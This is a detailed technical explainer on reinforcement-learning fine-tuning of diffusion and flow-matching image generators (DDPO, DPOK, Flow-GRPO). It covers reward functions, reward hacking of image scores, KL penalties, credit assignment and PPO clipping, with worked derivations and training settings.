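# Policy-gradient fine-tuning of diffusion models and KL penalties against reward hacking

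## Diffusion models, reward functions and reward hacking

Policy-gradient fine-tuning adjusts a trained image generator so that its pictures score higher on a chosen reward function. This function can be as simple as the image's file size or as complex as a neural network that estimates how much people would like the picture. The generator produces images, the function scores them, and training makes images like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Past a certain point, the scores usually keep rising while the pictures get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. A common safeguard is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the generator moves further from its state before fine-tuning.

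Two groups published such methods for text-to-image diffusion models in May 2023. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), from the University of California, Berkeley, and MIT, presented denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), from Google Research, Amazon and several universities, including Berkeley, presented diffusion policy optimization with KL regularization. Both groups started from Stable Diffusion, a freely available text-to-image model.

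### From noise to an image

The standard recipe for a diffusion model comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image x_0 and add a little Gaussian noise to it, again and again, for T steps (they used 1,000), until x_T is practically pure static. Nobody has to run these steps one at a time, because a single formula gives the image at any noise level:

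x_t = sqrt(a_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 − a_t) e

Here e is a new sample of standard Gaussian noise, and a_t is a preset number that falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. A neural network takes x_t and t and estimates e. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate over many images and all noise levels.

Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from static, x_T. At each denoising step the network estimates the noise in the current image, and from that estimate the sampler computes a mean: a slightly cleaner version of x_t. It then draws the next image from a Gaussian around this mean:

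p_theta(x_(t-1) | x_t) = N(mu_theta(x_t, t), sigma_t² I)

Theta denotes the network's parameters, mu_theta the mean, and sigma_t a spread that is fixed in advance and the same in every coordinate. The network therefore controls only where each Gaussian is centred, and fresh randomness enters at every step. Ho and colleagues argue that a Gaussian suffices for the reverse direction as long as each noising step was small. The whole chain x_T, ..., x_0 is called a trajectory. Black and colleagues used 50 denoising steps per image, compared with the original thousand. In Stable Diffusion, the x_t are compressed representations of images, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end, but the arithmetic is the same.

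This design matters for fine-tuning because the network can be used to compute the exact probability of any denoising step, which is sampled from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance. The probability of the finished image can't be computed, because it is an integral over every trajectory that could have ended there.

Most recent image generators are flow-matching models, which learn a velocity field that carries noise to images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) treats flow matching as one of several views of the same process.

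### Prompts and the guidance weight

A text-to-image model takes the prompt, c, as a further input, so that the noise estimate becomes e_theta(x_t, t, c). Used alone, this estimate tends to give pictures of mediocre quality that follow the prompt loosely. The usual cure is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly discard the condition (the prompt, in a text-to-image model) from some of the examples, so that one network learns to estimate the noise both with it and without it. At sampling time they mix the two estimates. In the notation of DDPO and DPOK:

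e_guided = w e_theta(x_t, t, c) + (1 − w) e_theta(x_t, t)

With a guidance weight w of 1, only the prompted estimate counts. A larger w extrapolates beyond it, away from what the network would have produced with no prompt at all. (Ho and Salimans number their weight from 0, so the 5.0 that Black and colleagues used would be 4.0 on the original scale.)

Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual samples but narrows their range. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for weights above 1, where samples match the prompt more closely but are less diverse. So samples drawn from a pretrained model at w = 5 already lack some of the variety in its training data before anyone applies a reward.

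### Why imitation is not enough

Lai and colleagues describe the aim of training any generative model as bringing the distribution of its outputs as close as possible to that of the data. The noise-prediction loss is a version of this aim. It doesn't measure whether a picture is what the user wants, so where the user's wishes differ from the training data, the model learns to match the data.

Fan and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion tends to produce pictures related to whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name and the web is full of pictures of its bottles. The model is imitating its training data correctly. Other goals can't be specified in a prompt because captions don't mention them. Black and colleagues point out that hardly anyone labels a picture with its file size, so users can't get a small file by prompting for one. Some prompts are also too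 far from the training data. In Black and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike".

### What the rewards compute

A reward function r takes a finished image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number. Reward functions in this field differ in what they measure and how much they rely on human judgement.

Black and colleagues fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels, saved each image as a JPEG and used the file size in kilobytes as the reward, adding a minus sign when they wanted compressible images rather than incompressible ones. This is a toy objective, but it is useful because measuring file size involves no judgement, so nobody can dispute the score's accuracy.

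The LAION aesthetic predictor, developed by a non-profit that compiles open datasets, estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a linear model that takes CLIP embeddings as input. These are lists of numbers that OpenAI's CLIP network uses to represent an image's content. More complex models fitted the ratings slightly better, but when he and his colleagues compared the rankings by eye, they preferred the linear model's. The score doesn't depend on the prompt, so a beautiful picture isn't penalized for showing the wrong animal.

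Black and colleagues give the predictor's training data as 176,000 human ratings, and other accounts often repeat this figure. It covers only the AI-generated images, which are one of three sources. Schuhmann also lists a collection of logos and about 250,000 photographs from an online photography contest. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) count 428,632 training images in all, about 60% of them contest photographs. They also found that the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-generated images. The predictor thus reflects a fairly particular taste. When the team used it to score 81,444 artworks, 208 of 214 street scenes by Edouard Cortès reached 6.5, a common threshold for "high quality", compared with one of 762 works by Picasso.

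In their audit of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher and two reached 7. A fine-tuned model whose images average 8 or 9 is outside the range where almost all human art lies, so the linear formula is extrapolating. Black (2023) also admits in a footnote to *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the DDPO work, that the copy of the predictor used in the early experiments was "not exactly… correct" because of a technical problem involving number formats and the CLIP encoder.

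Preference models score the image and the prompt together. For ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators rank between four and nine images for the same prompt, which yielded 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. The network outputs a score f for each image, and training minimises

−log sigmoid(f(preferred image) − f(other image))

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only differences matter, so a score of zero has no special meaning; a lead of one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the leading image. On prompts held back from training, ImageReward picked the preferred image 65% of the time, against 57% for the LAION predictor and 50% for a coin. That sounds poor until one learns that the annotators agreed with each other at the same rate, 65%. ImageReward is roughly as good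 a judge as one more annotator would be, for pictures of the kind the annotators saw. Whether it remains one for pictures that a training run has shaped to please it is a separate question, and these figures do not bear on it. PickScore and HPS (the Human Preference Score, now in a second version) belong to the same family: *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) groups them with ImageReward as reward models built on human preferences.

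Rule-based checks test narrower properties of an image. GenEval, a benchmark for text-to-image models, runs an object detector on the image and compares the results with the prompt. If the prompt asks for three dogs, the detector should find three objects labelled "dog". An image of three dogs with distorted faces can still pass, provided the detector recognises them. An OCR reward uses text-recognition software to read the text in the image and measures how far it differs from the words in the prompt.

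Black and colleagues also tried a reward that falls between a rule and a preference model. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describes the generated image in a sentence, and the reward is how similar in meaning that description is to the original prompt. This requires no human ratings, but the reward can be only as accurate as LLaVA's description.

### Learning from scores alone

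A reward based on a JPEG encoder or an object count has no usable gradient to show how changing each pixel would affect the score. Policy-gradient training doesn't need this gradient. The trainer generates a batch of images, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the denoising steps behind above-average images more probable and those behind below-average images less probable. This requires only the samples, their scores and the log-probabilities of the steps.

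Language models had been fine-tuned with policy gradients for years, but in April 2023 Xu and colleagues argued that the same methods could not be applied to diffusion models, because a diffusion model yields no likelihood for a finished image. They instead sent gradients from ImageReward back into a single late denoising step, which requires a differentiable reward. A month later, DDPO and DPOK avoided the need for an image likelihood by treating each denoising step as a decision with its own probability. Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee had already used this idea with policy gradients in January to make a diffusion model match its data more closely. DDPO and DPOK applied it to rewards of a user's choosing.

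### Reward hacking

Every reward listed above is a proxy. An aesthetic score, for example, stands in for how attractive a picture is. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy rises while the quality it stands for falls. Black reports that this happened in all of the DDPO tasks, with the model destroying any meaningful content in its images when trained for long enough.

Reward hacking can happen even when the proxy is measured accurately. A JPEG encoder measures file size perfectly, and a model trained to produce large files eventually produces very large ones, full of high-frequency noise. The reward did not include the requirement that the picture still show an animal. Learned rewards have an additional weakness, because the scorer can be wrong about unusual images.

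Black and colleagues define overoptimisation a little differently, as high reward from a model that has moved too far from its pretraining distribution to be useful. The two definitions mostly pick out the same cases, but a model can move far from its pretraining distribution without getting worse. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the prompt "Four roses" with ImageReward until it drew flowers, which raised the average score from −0.52 to 1.12. The model had moved a long way for that prompt and had improved. A penalty on distance alone cannot distinguish this case from a bad one. Detecting hacking requires looking at the images or using a held-out metric, a score that played no part in the training.

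### KL divergence

To penalise distance one has to measure it, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p || q) = sum over x of p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities such as images. In words: draw outcomes from p, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under p than under q. The result is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, with no upper limit.

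Suppose that the pretrained model, p_pre, answers the prompt "a wolf" with a photograph half the time and a drawing half the time, and that the fine-tuned model, p_theta, produces drawings nine times out of ten. Then, with natural logarithms,

KL(p_theta || p_pre) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

Exchanging the two models gives a KL divergence of 0.51, because KL divergence is not symmetric. Lai and colleagues show that ordinary training corresponds to minimising KL(p_data || p_theta), which becomes infinite if the model assigns no probability to something in the data. Ordinary training therefore pushes the model to cover everything in the data. Fan and colleagues build their penalty on KL(p_theta || p_pre), which averages over the fine-tuned model's own images. If that model stops producing photographs of wolves, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69. If it turns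 every wolf into a kind of static that the pretrained model would produce once in a million attempts, the divergence is log 1,000,000, or 13.8. This KL penalty therefore heavily penalises images that the pretrained model would almost never make, but penalises a loss of variety fairly lightly.

### Two attitudes to the same failure

The May 2023 papers handled reward hacking differently. Black and colleagues used several rewards, trained on up to 398 prompts in one run, and applied no KL penalty. They write that they chose not to study overoptimisation. For each method, they manually picked the last saved version of the model before its images began to deteriorate. Fan and colleagues used a single reward, ImageReward, mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, and focused on the KL penalty. They worried that a model trained on the reward alone would overfit to it and lose the skill it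 had gained in pretraining. Black and colleagues refer readers to Fan and colleagues' paper, DPOK, for a study of the penalty, but they cite evidence from earlier work on reward models that it may achieve no more than stopping training early.

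## Treating denoising as a sequence of decisions

To compute a policy gradient, a trainer has to know how the log-probability of an output changes with the model's parameters. With a language model this is easy, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a diffusion model it isn't. For a finished image x_0 and a prompt c,

p_theta(x_0 | c) = integral over x_1, ..., x_T of p(x_T) p_theta(x_(T-1) | x_T, c) ... p_theta(x_0 | x_1, c)

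In Stable Diffusion, each x_t for a 512-by-512-pixel image consists of 16,384 numbers. With 50 denoising steps, the integral runs over about 800,000 dimensions, and nobody can evaluate it.

### The whole image as one action

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) gets around the obstacle by leaving the usual training procedure almost unchanged. The trainer generates a batch of images, gives each one a weight that grows with its reward, and runs ordinary noise-prediction training on the weighted batch. Kimin Lee and others had tried a single round of this earlier in 2023. Black and colleagues alternated sampling and training for many rounds and used the result as a baseline for DDPO. One of their weightings was

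weight(x_0, c) = exp(k r(x_0, c)) / Z

where k sets how sharply the weights favour high rewards and Z normalises them. With k = 1, an image that scores 2 counts 2.7 times as much as one that scores 1. Their other weighting kept every image above a threshold and discarded the rest, which amounts to repeated fine-tuning on a filtered selection of the model's own output.

In the language of reinforcement learning, RWR is a problem with a single decision: the prompt is the situation, the complete image is the action, and the reward arrives at once. If the trainer could compute log p_theta(x_0 | c), maximising its weighted average would approximately maximise expected reward within a limit on KL divergence. But the noise-prediction loss gives only a bound on that quantity:

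log p_theta(x_0 | c) ≥ constant − (weighted sum of squared prediction errors over all noise levels)

The inequality arises because the noising process is used to guess which chains led to x_0, and the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Reducing the prediction error therefore raises a lower bound on the log-probability. The gap between the bound and the log-probability also depends on theta, so training can raise the bound by narrowing the gap, without making the image more probable. Black and colleagues concluded that RWR has no proper theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimises the expected reward "only very approximately".

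### One denoising step as one action

DDPO and DPOK split the single decision into T smaller ones. This makes denoising a Markov decision process, the standard description of a problem in which someone acts repeatedly and each action affects the next situation.

| | One decision (RWR) | T decisions (DDPO and DPOK) |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt c | The prompt c, the step t and the current image x_t |
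| Action | The finished image x_0 | The next, less noisy image x_(t-1) |
| Policy | The probability of x_0 given c, which nobody can compute | The probability of x_(t-1) given x_t and c, which is a Gaussian |
| Transition | The process ends | x_(t-1) becomes the current image and t falls by one |
| Reward | r(x_0, c) | Zero at every step except the last, which earns r(x_0, c) |

A trajectory begins with a prompt from the training list and a sample of pure noise, x_T. The transition is deterministic because the action is the next state, so the randomness at each step comes only from the policy. In a game or a robotics task, the world may also respond unpredictably to an action. The rewards along a trajectory add up to r(x_0, c), so a model that is optimal for the T-step problem is also optimal for the original one.

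What the trainer gains is a probability that can be computed, because each step is Gaussian:

log p_theta(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) = −||x_(t-1) − mu_theta(x_t, t, c)||² / (2 sigma_t²) + constant

The double bars denote distance, and the constant contains no trainable parameters. If the trainer has stored x_t and x_(t-1), evaluating the expression takes one more prediction of the mean. The result is exact rather than a bound.

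*Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning* (Fan and Lee, 2023) had used this construction to train samplers that need only 10 steps. The reward came from a critic, a second network trained to score real and generated images as differently as possible.

### Deriving the gradient

The aim is to find the gradient of the expected reward, J(theta) = E[r(x_0, c)], where the model generates x_0. The derivation uses a single prompt c, since averaging over prompts at the end does not change the steps. Below, "grad" means the gradient with respect to theta.

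Start by averaging over whole trajectories instead of finished images. The reward depends only on the last image, but one can still write

J = integral over x_0, ..., x_T of p_theta(x_0, ..., x_T | c) r(x_0, c)

Now differentiate, moving the gradient inside the integral:

grad J = integral over x_0, ..., x_T of grad p_theta(x_0, ..., x_T | c) r(x_0, c)

This isn't yet something that samples can estimate, because grad p_theta is not a probability distribution. The log-derivative identity, grad p = p grad log p, puts the probability back:

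grad J = E[r(x_0, c) grad log p_theta(x_0, ..., x_T | c)]

The expectation is over trajectories from the current model. The probability of a trajectory is a product of steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p_theta(x_0, ..., x_T | c) = log p(x_T) + sum over t = 1, ..., T of log p_theta(x_(t-1) | x_t, c)

The initial static doesn't depend on theta, so its term disappears, which leaves

grad J = E[r(x_0, c) × sum over t = 1, ..., T of grad log p_theta(x_(t-1) | x_t, c)]

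The integral over trajectories is now an average, which the trainer can estimate by generating images. Everything inside the brackets is computable, and the formula does not contain the gradient of r. In reinforcement learning, this estimator is called REINFORCE.

Moving the gradient inside the integral requires some regularity. In Lemma 4.1 of DPOK, Fan and colleagues assume that p_theta(x_0, ..., x_T | c) r(x_0, c) and its gradient are continuous functions of theta. The earlier theorem by Fan and Lee also required continuity in the images, and the difference matters for rewards that jump. An object count changes abruptly when a detector stops recognising a dog. For any fixed trajectory, though, the reward is just a number, and multiplying a smooth function of theta by a number leaves it smooth. (Strictly, on an unbounded space one also needs an integrable bound on the gradient.)

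Unlike a fixed reward, Fan and Lee's critic changed along with the model. They showed that this adds nothing to the gradient. The best critic already maximises the gap between real and generated images, so a small change in the critic leaves the gap the same to first order.

An alternative to the policy gradient is to backpropagate the reward's gradient through all T denoising steps. Fan and Lee note that this gradient may vanish or explode over a long chain, that backpropagation uses a lot of memory, and that the scorer must have a useful gradient with respect to the image. The policy gradient avoids these problems, but its estimates are noisier. On toy datasets, Fan and Lee found that it did at least as well as backpropagation once they subtracted a baseline to reduce the noise.

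### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that the "image" is a single number and that at some step the model draws it from a Gaussian with mean 1.0 and sigma 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is

(sample − mean) / sigma²

Two trajectories pass through this step. In one, the sampled value is 1.2 and the final picture has an advantage of +1.5, meaning it scored well above the baseline. In the other, the sampled value is 0.9 and the final advantage is −0.5.

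| Sample | Gradient of log-probability | Advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 / 0.25 = −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

Both products are positive, so both samples push the mean up. The update moves the mean towards the good sample, which lay above it, and away from the bad sample, which lay below it. The average push is 0.7, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the mean rises to 1.07.

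In a real model, the mean is an image-sized array that the trainer can't set directly. Backpropagation turns the desired change in the mean into changes in the network's weights. The network uses the same weights for every step and every prompt, so an update for one picture of a wolf also changes the pictures it generates of other things.

### Using a batch more than once

The formula for grad J assumes that the trajectories come from the current model. After one update they no longer do, and the trainer ought to throw the batch away. That is expensive when every image takes 50 denoising steps to generate. Importance sampling allows further updates by reweighting the old samples. For any quantity f,

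E[f] under p_theta = E[f × p_theta / p_old] under p_old

where p_old is the model that generated the batch. Samples that the new model would produce more often count for more. For a whole trajectory, the correct weight is the product of T ratios, one for each step:

rho_t = p_theta(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) / p_old(x_(t-1) | x_t, c)

In the example above, once the mean has moved to 1.07, rho is 1.05 for the sample at 1.2 and 0.96 for the sample at 0.9. Those are mild corrections, but 50 of them multiply up quickly: 1.05 to the power of 50 is 11.5, and 0.95 to the power of 50 is 0.08. A few trajectories would dominate the batch. DDPO and DPOK therefore weight each step by its own ratio alone:

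grad J ≈ E[r(x_0, c) × sum over t of rho_t grad log p_theta(x_(t-1) | x_t, c)] under p_old

Both papers write this with an equals sign, which is correct only when p_theta and p_old are the same. An updated model would reach different intermediate images and continue differently from them, and the single-step ratio ignores both effects. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the missing term. If a two-step trajectory has ratios 1.1 and 1.2, its probability changes by a factor of 1.32, a rise of 0.32, but the separate changes add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30. The missing 0.02 is the product of the two changes. Such products are negligible when every ratio is close to 1, but they dominate when the ratios drift. With 50 ratios of 1.05, the separate changes add up to 2.5, but the true rise is 10.5.

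So the approximation is good for a few small updates and bad after that, which is why both methods can clip the ratios. Clipping is itself imprecise, as Ping and colleagues point out. If an update shifts the mean by d, and the original draw was the old mean plus sigma times z, then

log rho = z d / sigma − d² / (2 sigma²)

The last term is the negative of the KL divergence between the old and new steps. In the example its magnitude is about 0.01, whereas the term with z has a standard deviation of 0.14. A single ratio therefore depends much more on the random draw of z than on how far the model has moved.

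### One reward for the whole trajectory

The reward depends only on the finished image, so every step in a trajectory receives the same credit. If an image scores well, the update reinforces all 50 denoising steps, including any that made the image worse.

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to giving every step equal credit. First, early steps settle the layout and late ones settle texture and edges, yet a step that places an object gets the same credit as one that sharpens its outline. Coarse structure emerges from the noise first because natural images have most of their energy there, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale. Second, equal credit rewards mistakes that later steps repair. The paper shows two trajectories for one prompt whose estimated scores dip at different points before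 both recover to about 0.90. Equal credit treats the two almost identically and also reinforces the steps where the scores dipped.

This is true of any single trajectory, but it doesn't make the gradient wrong on average. If a step's random draw has no effect on the final score, draws on opposite sides of the mean push the mean in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel over many trajectories. An early mistake that later steps only sometimes repair lowers the average score of the trajectories that contain it, so the expected update discourages it. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate based on complete trajectories is unbiased. The same cancellation lets a trainer subtract a baseline from the reward without changing the expected gradient.

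The main drawback is variance. The gradient estimate for each step also depends on the random draws at all the other steps, and it takes many images to average out that noise. The estimates are also noisier at some steps than at others. If a draw is the mean plus sigma_t times z, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the mean is z / sigma_t. Its typical size is 2 when sigma_t is 0.5 and 20 when sigma_t is 0.05, even though the noise added at the smaller sigma_t barely changes the picture. Lee and colleagues likewise find the estimates least reliable at late, low-noise steps. In one experiment, they stopped training on the step with the noisiest estimates and used its share of the samples for other steps.

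Researchers have since proposed many ways to give each step its own credit. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) addresses the same problem of a single reward spread evenly over all steps. Savani and colleagues predict the finished picture from each x_t, score it, and credit the step with the change in score. These changes add up to the total improvement from the first prediction to the final image. On 256 prompts, they were largest at the early steps. *DenseGRPO* (2026) uses a similar reward but rescales it separately at each step. Savani and colleagues avoid this because it would magnify the noise in late steps, where the score changes little.

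Immediate credit is less noisy, but it can mislead because it penalises a step that lowers the predicted score now and makes a better picture possible later. Savani and colleagues cite a theoretical guarantee for greedy improvement that holds when gains diminish in a particular way, but they acknowledge that they have not verified this condition for their rewards. Branching avoids the problem but requires more sampling. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes two branching methods, TreeGRPO and TempFlow-GRPO, which start several continuations from the same x_t and compare the final rewards. Differences between the branches can only come from what happened after the split. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) also divides credit between regions of the picture, because one region can be good and another bad.

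### Adding randomness to flow-matching models

Everything so far depends on the sampler drawing each step at random. The standard sampler for a flow-matching model doesn't. In this literature, time runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, and a noisy image is x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t e. The network learns the velocity v, an estimate of e − x_0, and the sampler follows it in small steps of size h:

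x_(t-h) = x_t − h v

The sampler solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx = v dt, where v is the velocity, so the same initial noise always produces the same image. The denoising steps therefore have no Gaussian distribution whose log-probability a trainer could raise.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) solved this by replacing the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds noise during sampling. To keep this noise from spoiling the images, it uses an SDE with the same marginals as the ODE. This means that x_t has the same distribution, p_t, under both at every t, although the individual paths differ.

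The derivation compares how p_t changes over time. Under the ODE,

dp_t/dt = −div(v p_t)

where div is the divergence, the net flow out of a point. Under an SDE with drift f and noise strength s_t, the Fokker–Planck equation adds a term for spreading:

dp_t/dt = −div(f p_t) + (s_t² / 2) div(p_t grad_x log p_t)

Here grad_x is the gradient with respect to the image instead of the parameters. The two right-hand sides agree if f = v + (s_t² / 2) grad_x log p_t. That is the SDE from image to noise. Generation runs from noise to image, and a standard result on reversing such processes subtracts s_t² grad_x log p_t from the drift, which leaves

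dx = (v − (s_t² / 2) grad_x log p_t) dt + s_t dw

where dw is an increment of random noise and dt is negative. No extra network is necessary to find grad_x log p_t. For the straight-line mixture of image and noise it equals −e_est / t, where e_est = x_t + (1 − t) v is the noise estimate implied by the velocity. One step of the new sampler is therefore

x_(t-h) = x_t − h (v + s_t² e_est / (2t)) + s_t sqrt(h) z

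with z a fresh sample of standard Gaussian noise.

The noise in x_t has variance t². In addition to the ordinary velocity step, the sampler shrinks the coefficient of that noise from t to t − s_t² h / (2t), which lowers the variance by about s_t² h. It then adds fresh noise with variance s_t² h, so the overall noise level stays on schedule. Each step is now a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so the decision process, the gradient and the ratios carry over unchanged.

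Liu and colleagues set s_t = a sqrt(t / (1 − t)) and tested several values of a. At a = 0.1, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no additional benefit. Values above 1.0 damaged the images so badly that the reward fell to zero and training failed.

The marginals are exactly equal only for infinitely small steps. Liu and colleagues could see no difference between images from the two samplers with 40 steps, but with 10 steps colours drifted and details blurred. They still trained with 10 steps, which made training faster. The lower image quality was acceptable because the method only has to rank images that share the same defects. Savani and colleagues argue that reward models score noisy images less reliably because they learned from clean ones, and they propose a different SDE that gives cleaner samples.

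The derivation also relies on a link between v and p_t that flow-matching training creates but reward training does not enforce. After fine-tuning, the random and deterministic samplers could in principle produce different distributions of images, so experiments are needed to show whether an improvement learned with one carries over to the other. It did in Flow-GRPO, where Liu and colleagues generated images with the 40-step deterministic sampler at intervals during training and found that these improved too.

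### The likelihood bound revisited

Black and colleagues rejected RWR because it optimises a bound on the likelihood, but later work suggests that the bound was not the main problem.

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves that maximising DDPO's step-by-step log-probability is equivalent to ordinary denoising training with a noisy target, apart from errors due to finite steps. Pretraining teaches the network to recover the clean image x_0 from x_t, whereas DDPO's objective uses the slightly less noisy x_(t-1) as the target. Both objectives have the same optimum, but the noisy target gives estimates with higher variance. The paper's own method uses the clean target and multiplies the usual flow-matching loss for each image by that image's advantage. It matched Flow-GRPO's results with a fraction of the computation.

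*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the policy-gradient objective, the likelihood estimator and the sampler, all on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The likelihood estimator mattered most. Using a bound computed from the finished image alone led to faster training and higher scores than using the sum over denoising steps, and this held for several objectives.

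Liu and colleagues tried a version of RWR on the same Stable Diffusion model and saw no improvement over time, even when they regularly refreshed the training images. This is probably because RWR's weights are never negative, so the model imitates its better images more strongly but never moves away from its worse ones. Training with advantages can move it away from them, because advantages can be negative. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this explanation is an inference that has not been tested.

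Negative weights look risky with a lower bound on a probability, since lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the probability itself. Xue and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that, under idealised conditions and as long as the model is still the one that generated the images, the gradient of their loss at each noise level points in the same direction as DDPO's and differs only in length. Because the loss uses only finished images, the trainer can discard the intermediate ones and generate with any sampler, including the deterministic one that flow-matching models use by default.

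## Running the training

DDPO's training loop is the best to follow in detail because Black and colleagues published a full list of their settings, and much of the later work changes one part of the loop at a time.

### One iteration

Each iteration starts with 256 prompts drawn at random from a fixed list, which contains 398 animals for the file-size rewards and 45 common animals for the aesthetic reward. Stable Diffusion v1.4 then generates an image for each prompt in 50 denoising steps, with a guidance weight of 5.0.

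The trainer keeps the whole trajectory because the update needs every pair of x_t and x_(t-1) and the log-probability of each step under the model that took it. A DDPO sampler hosted by Hugging Face therefore returns the intermediate images and their log-probabilities along with the final images. The 51 compressed images in a trajectory take up only about 3.3 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

The decoder then turns each x_0 into an image, and the reward function scores the image. Scoring can take a lot of compute. For the reward based on LLaVA's descriptions, Black and colleagues ran LLaVA on a separate machine with eight GPUs.

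Next, the trainer converts each score into an advantage by subtracting the running mean of the rewards for that prompt and dividing by their running standard deviation. Suppose wolf images have averaged 6.0 on the aesthetic predictor and ant images 5.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new wolf image that scores 5.9 has an advantage of −0.5, and a new ant image that scores 5.7 has an advantage of +1.5, although the wolf scored higher. With one mean for all prompts, most wolves would count as successes and most ants as failures, whatever the model did. The resulting effects on the model would cancel out over many images, but they would make each update noisier.

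Finally, the trainer splits the 256 images into four minibatches of 64 and makes one update with each. An update adds up the gradients from all 50 denoising steps of its 64 images, or 3,200 steps in total. The trainer then discards the batch and generates a new one. Because each image contributes to only one update, the data stay recent. The first minibatch comes from the model being updated, and the last comes from the model as it was three updates earlier.

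At this rate, 50,000 images amount to about 195 iterations and 780 updates. They took about four hours on a v4-64 pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips. Fan and colleagues used much smaller batches for DPOK and updated more often:

| Setting | DDPO | DPOK, single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| Weights trained | The whole denoising network | Low-rank adapters |
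| Images per round | 256 | 10 |
| Updates per round | 4 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 1e-5 |
| Limit on gradient norm | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Clip range | 1e-4 | 1e-4 |

DPOK's 20,000 images per prompt thus gave 10,000 updates, more than ten times as many as DDPO made with 50,000.

Black later released a version of DDPO for ordinary GPUs. According to its instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *ddpo-pytorch* page, 100 iterations take about four hours on eight A100 GPUs. Someone with one small GPU can run the same experiment by processing one image at a time and accumulating the gradients, but it will take far longer. The default settings are meant only to get the code running quickly, according to the same instructions. Good results need many more images per iteration to estimate the average reward and the gradient well enough.

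### Clipping, and why the range is so small

For each denoising step, DDPO maximises an objective taken from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

min(rho_t A, clip(rho_t, 1 − eps, 1 + eps) A)

Here A is the advantage, rho_t is the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, and the clip function replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit. If A is positive, making the step more probable raises the objective until rho_t reaches 1 + eps, beyond which the gradient is zero. If A is negative, the gradient is zero below 1 − eps. The minimum keeps the gradient when the step's probability has moved the wrong way, so an update can still raise the probability of a good step after rho_t has fallen below 1 − eps. DPOK's published formula has no minimum, so taken literally it gives zero gradient for any step outside the range, including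 one that needs correcting.

Qiang Liu (2026) points out in lecture notes on PPO that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the clipping range but doesn't prevent it from leaving. Without any constraint, the best strategy on a fixed batch would be to push the ratio towards infinity for every sample with a positive advantage and towards zero for every sample with a negative one. A clipped ratio can still leave the range because all images share the same network weights, so an update for one image also changes the ratios for others.

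In other applications of PPO, the clip range eps is typically around 0.2. Black and colleagues found that they needed 1e-4, which is two thousand times smaller, and they do not explain why. A value this small seems to leave the model hardly any room to change.

The likely explanation is that the released code computes a step's log-probability as an average over the 16,384 numbers in the compressed image, when the true log-probability is the sum. The ratio in the code is therefore the 16,384th root of the true ratio. A limit of 0.0001 on the average is a limit of about 1.64 on the sum, so the true probability of a step can rise by a factor of about 5.1 or fall to about 0.19 of its old value before clipping applies. By that measure, DDPO's range is wider than the usual one. Clipping becomes common once an update has shifted the mean of a step by one or two sigma_t in total, or around 1% of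 sigma_t for each of the 16,384 numbers.

Averaging the log-probabilities makes the gradient 16,384 times smaller, but this largely cancels out because AdamW divides its updates by the size of recent gradients. Averaging also keeps the ratios so close to 1 that they barely reweight anything, so the clip just turns individual steps off. Using the same clip range of 1e-4 in code that sums the log-probabilities sets a much tighter limit.

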